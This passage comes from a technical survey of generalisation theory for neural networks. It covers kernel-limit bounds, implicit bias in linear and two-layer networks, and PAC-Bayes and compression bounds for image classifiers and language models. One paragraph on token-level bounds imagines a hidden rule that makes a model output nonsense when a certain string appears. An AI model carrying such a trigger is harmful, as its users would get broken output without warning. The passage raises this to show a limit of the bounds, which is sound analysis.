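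Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved a guarantee for this class. Their network uses ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The inputs have length 1, the labels lie between −1 and 1, and gradient descent trains only the first layer. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss on new data is at most

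√(2yᵀH⁻¹y / n) + a term of order √(log(n/(λ₀δ)) / n),

where λ₀ is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of H. The loss must lie between 0 and 1 and change no faster than the prediction does. The number of hidden units does not appear in the bound. If yᵀH⁻¹y stays below some number M however large the sample, a constant times (M + log(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough for error ε. For example, if the labels are β·x for a vector β of length 1, M is at most 9, and the first term falls to 0.1 at 1,800 examples. The theorem also covers even powers of β·x and sums of such functions. For deeper networks, *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) reports a bound by Cao and Gu of the same form, multiplied by the number of layers.

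The bound also passes the random-label test. In this setting every diagonal entry of H is ½, so the average of yᵀH⁻¹y over random ±1 labels is at least 2n. The first term is then typically about 2 or more, which makes the bound vacuous. Arora and colleagues found that this term rose with the test error as they replaced more of the true labels with random ones on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR.

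Very wide networks therefore meet all three requirements for a characterisation. The proofs need impractically large widths. One theorem in the same paper requires a number of hidden units proportional to n⁷, which is 10²¹ for a thousand examples, before other factors are included. But Lee and colleagues observed similar behaviour in networks of ordinary size, so the width is a smaller obstacle than the assumption that the units' responses stay fixed.

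### Deep linear networks

A deep network without nonlinear units is a product of matrices, f(x) = W_L⋯W₁x. It computes only linear functions, but training the factors has a different effect from training the product directly.

The simplest example is a product s = ab of two weights that start equal and have to match a target number σ. If gradient descent takes infinitely small steps (gradient flow) on ½(s − σ)², then

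ds/dt = 2s(σ − s).

The product grows slowly while it is small, and faster if the target σ is larger. Starting from one millionth, it reaches half its target after about 0.8 units of time if σ = 10 and about 6.9 if σ = 1. A single weight trained directly from near zero would take about 0.7 in both cases.

Saxe and others extended this calculation to matrices in 2014, according to Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. A matrix acts along a set of independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value, and its rank is the number of nonzero singular values. If the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance and the starting weights are aligned with the task, each direction follows its own equation of this type, so the network learns the strongest directions first. *Gradient Descent for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2020) gives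 explicit time intervals during which the product of the weight matrices is close to the best approximation of the target with a chosen rank.

Low-rank matrices are a convenient hypothesis class because they have few free parameters, and sample complexity grows roughly with that number. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has a million entries, but one of rank 5 has only 9,975 free parameters. The hard part is proving that training stays in this class when the data leave much of the matrix undetermined, for example because most entries are missing. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) cites several proofs that gradient descent recovers a low-rank matrix without an explicit penalty, and reports that extra layers strengthen the bias towards low rank.

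No general formula for this bias is known. According to *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), Gunasekar and others conjectured that training from small weights minimises the sum of the singular values, but later work suggested that no norm describes the bias. Evidence suggests that gradient flow from infinitesimally small weights is equivalent to raising the rank step by step, a heuristic that isn't guaranteed to find the lowest rank. In *Implicit Bias in Matrix Factorization and its Explicit Realization*, Hou, Sra and Yurtsever (2025) add that ordinary factorisation gives only approximately low rank. They also note that many theories assume the weights stay bounded, although the bias persists in experiments where they do not. Even for linear networks, the link to training is complete only in special cases.

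### Two-layer networks with small weights

Two-layer ReLU networks can represent nonlinear functions and learn features, yet theorists can describe exactly what small weights imply about the function. In *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019) allowed any number of hidden units and measured each function by half the smallest sum of squared weights among the networks that compute it. The sum leaves out the biases, which shift where each unit switches on.

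With one input, a hidden unit contributes a·ReLU(w(x − b)), a function with a single bend at b. Doubling w and halving a leaves the function unchanged, so the cheapest version has |a| = |w| and costs |a||w|. This is also the amount by which the slope changes at the bend. The cost of a function therefore depends on how much its slope changes in total. Savarese and colleagues proved that it equals

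max( ∫|f″(x)|dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| ).

The integral is the total variation of the slope, so it counts sharp corners as well as gradual curves. For example, a tent function that is flat up to 0, rises to height 1 at x = 1, falls back to 0 at x = 2 and then stays flat has slopes 0, 1, −1 and 0, so its norm is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. A tent of the same height but a tenth of the width has norm 40. The straight line f(x) = x has no bends, but its slopes at the two ends add up to 2, so its norm is 2. Each of the two units in ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) contributes 1.

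Joining neighbouring data points with straight lines always gives a fit with the lowest possible penalty, but often not the only one, because spreading a bend over an interval can incur the same penalty as a sharp corner. In the kernel regime, one-dimensional networks produce smoother curves. *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Williams, Trager and colleagues, 2019) shows that these networks fit cubic splines when their starting weights are uniformly distributed, while networks whose units adapt to the data favour linear splines with bends near the data points.

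The functions of cost at most B form a hypothesis class with a provable bound on the generalisation gap. Up to an added constant, each function is a weighted average of single units scaled by B or −B. An average cannot fit random labels better than its best member, so the Rademacher complexity of the class is B times that of single units. With n training examples, inputs between −1 and 1, and a bounded loss, the generalisation gap is at most of order B/√n, regardless of the number of hidden units. A constant multiple of B²/ε² examples is therefore enough to bring the gap below ε.

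If training includes a penalty on squared weights, the link to this class is exact at the global optimum. Minimising the penalised loss over the weights is the same as minimising it over functions, where each function's penalty is the smallest weight penalty needed to represent it, provided there are slightly more hidden units than data points. This does not guarantee that gradient descent finds that optimum.

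Gradient descent can find the fit with the smallest weight norm even without a penalty on the weights. Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022), in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss*, proved this for gradient flow starting from infinitesimally small weights when all training inputs are perpendicular to each other. The hidden units first turn towards a few directions while remaining small. One group then grows until it fits the positive labels, and another grows until it fits the negative ones. Boursier and colleagues expect the result to hold more widely, but the assumption is strong, since at most 3,072 CIFAR-10 images could be mutually perpendicular and the training set has 50,000.

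*A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie, Soudry and colleagues, 2019) extends the formula for the smallest weight norm needed to represent a function to several inputs. It replaces the second derivative with a measure of how the function's integrals over hyperplanes (its Radon transform) change as each hyperplane shifts. In more than one dimension, piecewise linear functions that vanish outside a bounded region generally require an infinite norm. The paper also gives a function of two inputs that a network with two hidden layers can represent with a small norm but a network with one hidden layer cannot represent with any finite norm. The formula is therefore specific to one hidden layer, and deep residual networks need other norms, which relate to circuit size.

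### What a fixed kernel cannot do

Ongie and colleagues also showed that no kernel norm equals this cost. The difference affects how many examples a learner needs, as a simple problem shows. Each input consists of d random signs, +1 or −1, and the label is the product xᵢxⱼ of two of them, but the learner does not know which two.

With a kernel chosen before seeing the labels, a kernel method always predicts with a combination of the n functions K(x₁, ·), …, K(xₙ, ·). There are N = d(d − 1)/2 possible targets, and on uniformly random inputs they are mutually orthogonal, like perpendicular unit vectors. An n-dimensional space can capture at most n units of squared length from them in total. Averaged over the targets, the squared error is therefore at least 1 − n/N, and an average error of ε requires

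n ≥ (1 − ε)·d(d − 1)/2.

With d = 1,000, a kernel method therefore needs at least 449,550 examples to reach a squared error of 0.1, compared with an error of 1 for always answering 0. The argument applies to the neural tangent kernel of any architecture because it requires only that the kernel be fixed.

For a two-layer ReLU network the same target is simple, because xᵢxⱼ = |xᵢ + xⱼ| − 1 and two hidden units can compute the absolute value with a total norm of 2√2, however large d is. The smallest-norm network that fits the data therefore has norm at most 2√2. Since the inputs have length √d, the Rademacher argument bounds its generalisation gap by a constant times √(d/n). If we cut off its predictions at ±1, a constant times d/ε² examples are enough for a squared error of ε. The constant in the standard proof is in the thousands, so this upper bound falls below the kernel lower bound only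 for large d. But when d grows tenfold, any kernel method needs about a hundred times as many examples, while the network's upper bound rises only tenfold. For products of k signs, known as sparse parities, the kernel requirement grows to about dᵏ/k!.

This proof concerns the network with the smallest weight norm, but doesn't show that gradient descent finds it. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, Chizat and Bach (2020) studied infinitely wide two-layer classifiers trained with the logistic loss, a standard loss that never quite reaches zero. They proved that if training converges, it yields the classifier with the largest margin for a given weight norm, where the margin is the confidence of the least confident correct answer. The theorem covers smooth units such as squared ReLUs but not ordinary ReLUs, and it doesn't bound the training time. Chizat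 and Bach also derived generalisation bounds that do not grow with the input dimension when the labels depend on only a few directions in the input space. Simon and colleagues list several later proofs that fully nonlinear networks need fewer examples than kernel methods on such targets, mostly with Gaussian inputs.

The gap also appears on real images. *Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks, Going Beyond Two Layers* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang, 2018) cites CIFAR-10 results in which a residual network reached about 96% accuracy and an infinitely wide network in the kernel limit reached about 77%. The neural tangent kernel therefore exactly describes a learner that is clearly worse than the networks people use.

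### Three-layer networks that learn smaller ones

Allen-Zhu and colleagues proved the result on three-layer networks that Kosoy mentions as a lead. Their hypothesis class contains smaller three-layer networks with smooth units. In its basic form, each output is

Σᵢ aᵢ Φᵢ(Σⱼ vᵢⱼ φⱼ(wⱼ·x)),

with p₁ outer units Φᵢ and p₂ inner units φⱼ. The full class also allows each outer term to be multiplied by another sum of inner units. The learner is a much wider ReLU network.

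Let OPT be the lowest expected loss that any function in the class achieves. For any chosen γ up to ¼, the trained network has, with probability at least 99%, an expected loss of at most (1 + γ)·OPT + ε. For k outputs, and up to logarithmic factors, it is enough to have

(C_Φ · C_φ · √p₂ · p₁ · k² / ε)²

examples. C_φ measures how complicated the inner units are, and C_Φ measures the outer units at a scale set by the inner ones. The number of examples is therefore polynomial in the size and complexity of the smaller network, but depends only logarithmically on the width of the trained one. The guarantee is agnostic and holds for every data distribution.

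Plain stochastic gradient descent is enough for two-layer networks, and the count is C²k³p²/ε² up to logarithmic factors, where p is the number of hidden units in the target and C is a milder measure of complexity. In that proof, the weights stay close to their starting values, as in the kernel limit. In the three-layer case, the weights move far enough for the two trained layers to influence each other, and the proof approximates the network by a quadratic function of the weights instead of a linear one.

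This kind of theorem is promising because it connects a class stated in advance to a learner that runs in polynomial time, but its bound is too large to guarantee anything for a real dataset. To compute C_φ, one writes the unit as a power series and multiplies the coefficient of zⁱ by a factor that includes the i-th power of a large constant, for which Allen-Zhu and colleagues suggest 10⁴. Even for one cubic inner unit, one linear outer unit and one output, the formula then gives more than 10⁵⁶ examples. This is only an upper bound on the number of examples needed, and its constants are probably very loose.

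The training procedure also differs from ordinary practice. It keeps the output layer fixed, shrinks the network gradually, penalises weights that are spread unevenly across units, and adds random noise and sign flips. Allen-Zhu and colleagues think most of these changes are unnecessary in practice, but the proof uses them. They left networks with more layers as an open problem. Their result also does not cover targets with ReLU units, because the smooth functions they know of that approximate a ReLU to accuracy ε have a complexity exponential in 1/ε.

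### How far the solvable cases now reach

Simon and colleagues review what theorists have added since. The most important addition is that very wide networks can learn features if they are scaled differently, so infinite width is not what keeps the features fixed in the kernel limit. Dividing the output by the width instead of its square root makes the weights move further to fit the same data. Yang and Hu extended this idea to networks of any depth, and engineers now use the resulting rules to tune training settings on small models and transfer them to large ones.

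Theorists have also studied infinitely deep residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the output of the previous one. If the corrections shrink as 1/depth, the signal changes smoothly from layer to layer, but if they shrink as 1/√depth, it moves like a diffusing particle. Transformers trained with these two scalings reach qualitatively different solutions, and Simon and colleagues say it is unclear which limit matters more. Transformers can also have more or larger attention heads, which combine information from different positions in the text, and they can process longer texts. Solvable models exist for attention, simple associative memories and networks that learn modular arithmetic, but each covers only one mechanism, and no common framework connects them.

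Most of this work describes how training proceeds but does not name a hypothesis class. In the feature-learning limit, theorists can write equations for how the population of hidden units evolves, but in general they must solve them for the given data to find out which function results. The set of possible results is then again "whatever gradient descent returns". Simon and colleagues also favour accurate predictions of average behaviour over rigorous worst-case bounds, so a successful theory of this kind might predict a network's error without guaranteeing a limit on it. They list as an open problem whether deep networks minimise some precise measure of complexity among the functions with low loss, and if so, which measure.

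Fine-tuning, the further training of a trained model on a smaller dataset, may be closer to a solved case. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that language models stay nearly linear in their weights during fine-tuning. The relevant kernel then comes from the gradients of the pretrained model, and anyone with the weights can compute it. Because the pretrained weights are fixed before the new data arrive, the functions with a small norm under this kernel form a legitimate hypothesis class for fine-tuning. A guarantee based on this kernel would limit the error on new examples of the fine-tuning task, but the kernel results from pretraining, for which nobody has a comparable description.

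## Can a bound computed after training stand in for a known class?

PAC-Bayes bounds put an upper limit on a trained network's true error, even if nobody can state the inductive bias of its training. A theorist fixes a prior before seeing the data, and the bound computed after training rises with the divergence between that prior and the trained network. The prior does not have to match the network's actual inductive bias, so the method applies to networks of any kind, including language models with 70 billion weights. For the same reason, it is doubtful that such a bound can replace a known hypothesis class.

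### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns randomised predictors. Let P be a prior over hypotheses and Q any other distribution over them, which may depend on the training data. To label an input, the predictor draws a hypothesis from Q and gives its answer. Write r(h) for the true error of a hypothesis h, r̂(h) for its error on the n training examples, and r(Q) and r̂(Q) for the averages of these over draws from Q. David McAllester proved the first version in the 1990s, and Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give a later and tighter one. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, every Q satisfies

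r(Q) ≤ r̂(Q) + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n).

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over draws from Q. It is zero if Q equals P. If Q is P restricted to a region that holds a thousandth of the prior's weight, the divergence is ln 1000, or about 6.9. The term ln(2√n/δ) is small, about 9 for 50,000 examples and 95% confidence. The theorem holds for every Q simultaneously, so one may choose Q after training.

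The proof combines a change of measure with a concentration inequality. The change of measure replaces an average over Q, which depends on the data, with an average over P, which does not. For any function φ of the hypothesis,

E_Q[φ] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[e^φ].

This is because the average of e^φ over P equals the average of e^(φ − ln(Q/P)) over Q. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithm, so ln E_P[e^φ] is at least E_Q[φ] − KL(Q‖P).

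Now take φ(h) = 2n(r(h) − r̂(h))². For a single hypothesis fixed in advance, r̂(h) is the average of n independent outcomes, and a concentration inequality of Andreas Maurer's implies that e^φ averages at most 2√n over random training sets. Because P does not depend on the data, the average over both hypotheses and training sets is also at most 2√n. By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore, E_P[e^φ] is at most 2√n/δ, and the change of measure gives

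2n·E_Q[(r(h) − r̂(h))²] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ).

The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so the left side is at least 2n(r(Q) − r̂(Q))². Dividing by 2n and taking the square root completes the proof.

A finer measure of the difference between two error rates gives a sharper result by the same route:

r̂(Q)·ln(r̂(Q)/r(Q)) + (1 − r̂(Q))·ln((1 − r̂(Q))/(1 − r(Q))) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n.

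This version's limit on r(Q) never exceeds 100%, and it is much lower than the square-root limit when the training error is small. Most of the bounds on image classifiers below use this version or a close variant.

### From file size to error rate

If Q puts all its weight on one network h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), and the theorem becomes the Occam bound apart from the small logarithmic term. A compression format can serve as the description language, so a network whose compressed file has ℓ bits gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), and the divergence is ℓ·ln 2. (Marking the end of each file adds about 2·log₂ℓ bits.) If the network makes no training errors and we drop the small terms, the sharper version reduces to

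r(h) ≤ 1 − 2^(−ℓ/n).

A file with one bit per training example thus guarantees an error of at most 50%. Suppose a network fits all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and compresses to 1 kB, or 8,192 bits. That is 0.16 bits per image, and with the small terms included, the network's true error is at most 10.8% with 95% confidence. The square-root version of the bound gives 24%. Both bounds depend on how small the file can be while the network still fits the data.

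### Image classifiers

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained useful numbers for networks with far more weights than training examples. The task was to tell the digits 0–4 from the digits 5–9 in 55,000 MNIST images. They first trained fully connected networks in the ordinary way and then replaced each weight with a bell curve. In the prior, the curve for each weight is centred on its random starting value and has variance λ. In Q, it is centred near the trained value and has an adjustable variance s. A weight whose centre has moved a distance d adds

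½(d²/λ + s/λ − 1 − ln(s/λ))

to the divergence. A weight that has not moved and tolerates as much noise as the prior contains adds nothing, while one that has moved far or needs a precise value adds a lot. Dziugaite and Roy ran gradient descent on the bound itself, which widened the curves as far as the training error allowed.

For a network with 600 hidden units and 471,000 weights, the divergence was 5,144, equivalent to a 0.9 kB file. The bound was 16.1%, while the measured test error was 3.4% for the randomised network and 1.8% for the original. Across six architectures with up to 2.4 million weights, the bounds ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%. With random labels, the divergence rose to 201,131 and the bound, in its square-root form, reached 135%.

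Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, used compression to compute a bound. They observed that any compression scheme amounts to a prior, because good compression assigns the shortest codes to the most probable models. They took MobileNet, a small ImageNet classifier, deleted 67% of its weights, rounded the others to values from a short list, and added as much noise as the network could tolerate. The compressed file was 452 kB, and the tolerance to noise reduced its effective size to 350 kB. The resulting bound on the error was 96.5%, compared with a measured error of about 40% and 99.9% for random guessing. The square-root formula would give more than 120% for the same figures.

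*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) makes the files smaller by restricting the weights during training to θ₀ + Mw, where θ₀ is a random starting point, M a fixed random matrix and w a vector with a few thousand entries. Anyone with the random seed can regenerate θ₀ and M, so the file needs to contain little besides w. For CIFAR-10, w had 3,500 entries rounded to 7 values, and the file took up 1.2 kB. The bound was 58.2%, compared with 89.9% for the best earlier method without a data-dependent prior. On all ten MNIST digits, the bound fell from Zhou and colleagues' 46% to 11.6%, but on ImageNet it fell only from 96.5% to 93.5%.

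The networks these bounds apply to are poor classifiers. The file size and the bound together imply that the CIFAR-10 network mislabels roughly a third of its training images. The small Inception network in the random-label experiments of Zhang, Bengio and colleagues fitted all of its training images and had a test error of 14%.

Lotfi and colleagues also found that the bounds depend on structure in the data. On normal CIFAR-10 images, a convolutional network had a better bound than a fully connected one with the same number of weights. Scrambling the pixels made the convolutional network much less compressible, and its bound became the worse of the two. With shuffled labels, every bound was 100%. Using the full training set for each gradient step instead of small random batches hardly changed the bound (75.3% and 74.7% for an 18-layer residual network), which suggests that the randomness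 of the usual training method does not make these networks compressible.

The bound can be lower if the prior may depend on part of the training data. For example, one can train a network on 80% of the examples, centre the prior on it, and compute the bound from the other 20%. This is valid because the prior is fixed before those remaining examples are used, and it lowered the CIFAR-10 bound to 16.6%. But Lotfi and colleagues found that the best such bounds came from not adapting the network to the remaining examples at all. The bound then serves the same purpose as measuring the error on held-out data, and it doesn't explain the learning that produced the prior. Similarly, in transfer learning, a prior centred on a network already trained on ImageNet gave a CIFAR-10 bound of 35.1%, but this bound covers only the fine-tuning.

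### Language models with documents as data points

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the preceding ones. Its loss on a token is −log₂ of the probability it gave to that token, measured in bits. Guessing uniformly among the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-2 gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token, so a bound on the loss is informative only if it is below that figure.

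The standard theorem does not apply to this task, because the loss has no upper limit and tokens in the same text are not independent. The loss is unlimited because a model can give the correct token a probability arbitrarily close to zero. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, bounded the loss by mixing the model's predictions with a small share α of uniform guessing. This keeps the loss on any token within an interval of length Δ = log₂(1 + (1 − α)V/α), where V is the number of possible tokens. With α = 0.1, the interval is about 19 bits for GPT-2. They handled the dependence by treating each document as one data point, with the average loss over its tokens as the error. The resulting bound is the Occam bound with its second term multiplied by Δ.

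A web-text collection has far fewer documents than tokens, so the compressed model files had to be extremely small. Lotfi and colleagues trained a network with GPT-2's architecture and 124 million weights. They allowed only low-rank changes to some of its weight matrices and generated those changes from a short vector. The bound on the model's loss was 12.12 bits per token, and its measured loss was 10.53. The same architecture trained normally had a measured loss of 4.35 bits per token, but its bound was 70.76, which is vacuous. The compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text, so the guarantee applied to a model with little practical use.

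### Tokens as data points

The next step was to count every token as a data point. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, proved that for a sequence of m tokens, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model h satisfies

average expected loss on a fresh next token ≤ average loss on the actual tokens + Δ√((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

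The proof does not require independent tokens. Given the text before position i, the difference between the loss at i and its expected value is zero on average, so the running total of these differences is a martingale. Azuma's inequality bounds such totals about as tightly as sums of independent terms.

If documents average 1,000 tokens, the penalty for a given file shrinks by a factor of √1000, or about 32. Ordinary rounding of the weights after training is then enough compression, so the bounds apply to models that write fluently. The table gives Lotfi and colleagues' results for pretrained GPT-2 models and Meta's LLaMA2 models. They evaluated GPT-2 on 9 billion tokens of web text and LLaMA2, in public versions that store about 2 bits per weight, on a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens.

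| Model | Weights | Bound, bits per token | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 8.50 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 | 774 million | 10.47 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2 | 7 billion | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2 | 13 billion | 4.51 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2 | 70 billion | 6.39 | 14.97 |

In both families the bound is worse for the larger models because their files are longer. A model with 70 billion weights at 2 bits each takes 140 billion bits, so the square root in the formula is about 0.20. With α = 0.1, the interval Δ is about 18 bits and the penalty is about 3.6 bits per token. For the model with 7 billion weights, the penalty is about 1.2 bits per token.

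Lotfi and colleagues checked whether simple word statistics could explain a figure like 7.6 bits. They computed the same bound for Markov chains, which predict each token from the last few tokens using stored frequencies. The best chain used one previous token and had a bound of 10.5 bits. A chain that used four had a bound of 22.4 bits because it had to store many more frequencies. By this measure, the network captures regularities that such tables cannot express compactly.

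However, the token-level bound limits an unusual quantity, the model's prediction error when each context in the sequence is held fixed and only the next token is drawn again. It therefore doesn't cover new contexts, whereas a document-level bound covers new documents from the same source. Suppose we add a rule that makes the model output nonsense whenever a certain 20-character string appears, and the string never occurs in the evaluation text. The rule adds a few hundred bits to a model file of billions and leaves the bound practically unchanged, however often users type the string.

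Lotfi and colleagues reply that many different tokens can follow most contexts, so a model cannot do well on the redrawn tokens by memorising the original ones. This argument is sound. They also estimated the bounded quantity for GPT-2 models of several sizes and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. This is weak evidence, since almost any measure that improves with model size would correlate with accuracy across one family of models.

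### Networks as they come out of training

All the bounds so far cover a compressed, rounded or randomised copy of the network, but several recent works aim to certify the original. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, report bounds for 30 unmodified ImageNet classifiers with up to 645 million weights. They divide the space of images into 200 regions and add to the training error a margin that depends on how the training images are distributed among the regions. When they placed the regions at random, the margin was 36.65 percentage points for every network.

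A margin that does not depend on the model cannot be valid for models fitted to the training data. The network that Zhang and colleagues trained on randomly labelled ImageNet images had a training error of 4.8%. Since the images are the same, the formula would give an upper bound of about 41% on the true error, but the true error on random labels is 99.9%. The theorem therefore cannot hold as stated, and the 30 certificates are not evidence of a guarantee.

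Bazinet and colleagues take a sounder approach, training a simpler surrogate that has a good error bound from PAC-Bayes, compression or a related theory, then measuring how often it disagrees with the original network on fresh unlabelled inputs. The original can be wrong only where the surrogate is wrong or the two disagree. If the surrogate's error is at most 20% and the two disagree on at most 10% of inputs, the original errs on at most 30%. The method works for any architecture and training procedure, and they apply it to an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and to GPT-2 on product reviews.

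Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the tightest recent bounds for image classifiers in *Escaping Parameter Space*. They split the training set into five parts and train a copy of the network on each combination of four. They then label each image in the left-out part by a vote among its nearest neighbours in the copy's last hidden layer. The bound adds the error rate of this vote, the rate at which the vote and the copy disagree, and the rate at which the copy and the full network disagree on unlabelled images, with a small allowance for sampling error in each. The full network can be wrong on an image only if at least one of these errors or disagreements occurs, so the sum bounds its error rate. For a 50-layer residual network, the bound was 12.4% on CIFAR-10 and 44.6% on the harder, 100-category CIFAR-100. For an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, it was within 8.0 percentage points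 of the measured test error.

These bounds are tight because they use held-out data, which serve the same purpose as the prior in a PAC-Bayes bound. Because the left-out images are labelled, measuring the copy's error on them directly would give a limit at least as low as the one obtained through neighbours. Using neighbours is still useful for diagnosis. When Göring and colleagues deliberately destroyed the grouping of images by class in the last hidden layer, the network still fitted its training data perfectly but no longer generalised. This is evidence about how networks generalise, but the proof contains no hypothesis class or prior that a theorist could use in another theorem.

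For language models, *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) replaces the count of weights with a count of active features in the network's internal signals. The bound is 14.84 bits per token for GPT-2 small and 13.60 for Google's Gemma-2B, compared with 15.62 and 17.97 for guessing, so it is much looser than the token-level bounds. Other work extends the approach beyond pretraining. For example, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers training on tasks whose answers a program can check.

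*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) studies a case where the hypothesis class is easy to write down because the model's weights stay fixed and the learner searches only for a good prompt. A prompt of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 780 bits to specify, so with a uniform prior and 1,000 examples, the square-root bound allows a generalization gap of about 52 percentage points. With 100 examples the bound is vacuous, which motivates the paper's search for more informative priors. As with fine-tuning near a pretrained model, the class is clear only because the pretrained network is taken as given.

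### Which part of a characterisation is missing

To characterise deep learning by a prior over short descriptions, we need an argument that trained networks behave like a learner with that prior. This argument was missing from the start, and non-vacuous bounds do not supply it. Wilson himself points out that the prior in the bound need not be the one the model uses, and that a poor match only makes the bound looser.

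This is convenient for computing bounds but makes the bounds poor evidence about a network's inductive bias. A Gaussian prior centered on the starting weights and a prior favoring networks that compress to short files in a random subspace both give non-vacuous bounds on MNIST. These priors differ, so at most one can match the network's inductive bias, and probably neither does. A good bound shows that training ended in a region to which the chosen prior gives reasonable weight. It doesn't show which of the many functions in that region training would find, or where training would end up on another dataset.

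For the same reason, the bounds do not give a sample complexity in advance. Working out how many examples a new task will need requires the length of the compressed file, which nobody knows before training the network. A compression bound certifies one trained network, but the argument from regret bounds to safe behaviour needs a theorem about all learners of a certain kind.

The certified network also often differs from the one in use. The difference can be large, as with the ordinary GPT-2-style model at 4.35 bits and its certified counterpart at 10.53 bits. The disagreement method avoids this mismatch for a particular network, but it needs fresh unlabelled data from the same source as the training data.

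The theory normally assumes that the examples used to compute a bound come from the same source as the examples it covers. Göring and colleagues report an upper limit of 43.0% on the error rate for ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of test images on which classifiers do worse than on the original. They computed it from errors on labelled ImageNet-V2 images, using features from a pretrained network called DINOv2. The guarantee therefore covers more images like those, and computing it required labelled examples from the new source.

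### Do the bounds explain why networks generalise?

A test set gives a much more accurate estimate of error than these bounds do. In Dziugaite and Roy's experiment, 10,000 held-out images were enough to place the true error within half a percentage point of the measured error, whereas the PAC-Bayes bound was nearly five times the measured error. The purpose of the bounds must therefore be to explain generalisation, and researchers disagree about how well they do so.

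Wilson holds that these bounds already explain the essential facts. After training a network with any optimiser, one can compute a guarantee from its training loss and the size of its stored file. The bounds also pass the random-label test. Zhou and colleagues proved a matching limit on compression, showing that a learner's outputs cannot compress well if it overfits on average.

Two pieces of Wilson's evidence are weaker than they look. He cites the 16.6% bound on CIFAR-10 as surprisingly tight, but it comes from a data-dependent prior, and Lotfi and colleagues, including Wilson, argue in the same paper that such bounds do not explain generalisation. He also writes that recent bounds become tighter as models grow. The document-level bounds improved slightly, from 12.12 bits at 124 million weights to 12.01 at 849 million, but the token-level bounds in the table get worse with size. The compression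 bounds for image classifiers also favour small networks, although larger ones tend to generalise better in practice.

Critics object that PAC-Bayes, compression and related methods are oversold because they all rely on robustness to noise, which is an imperfect proxy for generalisation. A broad Q has a low error only if the network tolerates random changes to its weights, and rounding works only if it tolerates small ones. But a network's tolerance to noise can change while the function it computes stays the same. For example, if a hidden unit contributes a·ReLU(wx), multiplying w by 100 and dividing a by 100 leaves the output unchanged for every input, but a disturbance of fixed size in a now has 100 times the effect. This rescaling can greatly change the divergence in a bound like Dziugaite and Roy's without changing the true error.

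Wilson concedes that flatness, the usual measure of this tolerance, depends on how one writes down the weights, and that flatter solutions do not always generalise better. He maintains that flatness is still connected to generalisation because flatter solutions are more compressible. How one writes down the weights matters less for compression bounds, since a file can record the scale of each layer in a few bits. Compressibility implies generalisation, but Lotfi and colleagues do not claim the converse, and a network may generalise well even though nobody can find a short file for it.

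The bounds also don't explain why training on real data produces networks that compress well. The 2022 experiments show that a CIFAR-10 classifier much better than chance fits into 1.2 kB, but the experimenters forced this compression by restricting training to 3,500 dimensions. To show that ordinary training tends to produce compressible networks without such a restriction, we have to look at the functions that networks compute, because many weight settings with different tolerances to noise compute the same function.

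## Do randomly chosen weights already favour simple functions?

Suppose we repeatedly set a network's weights at random, without training, and record which function it computes each time. Some functions turn up far more often than others, and the common ones tend to be simple. The frequencies form a prior over functions that we can state without reference to training, which is the first requirement for a characterisation. We still have to prove something about learning with this prior and show that trained networks behave as if they used it.

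### From weights to functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) study the parameter-function map, which takes each setting of the weights to the function those weights compute, in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. Given a distribution over weights, such as the one used to initialise training, the prior probability P(f) of a function f is the probability that randomly drawn weights compute f.

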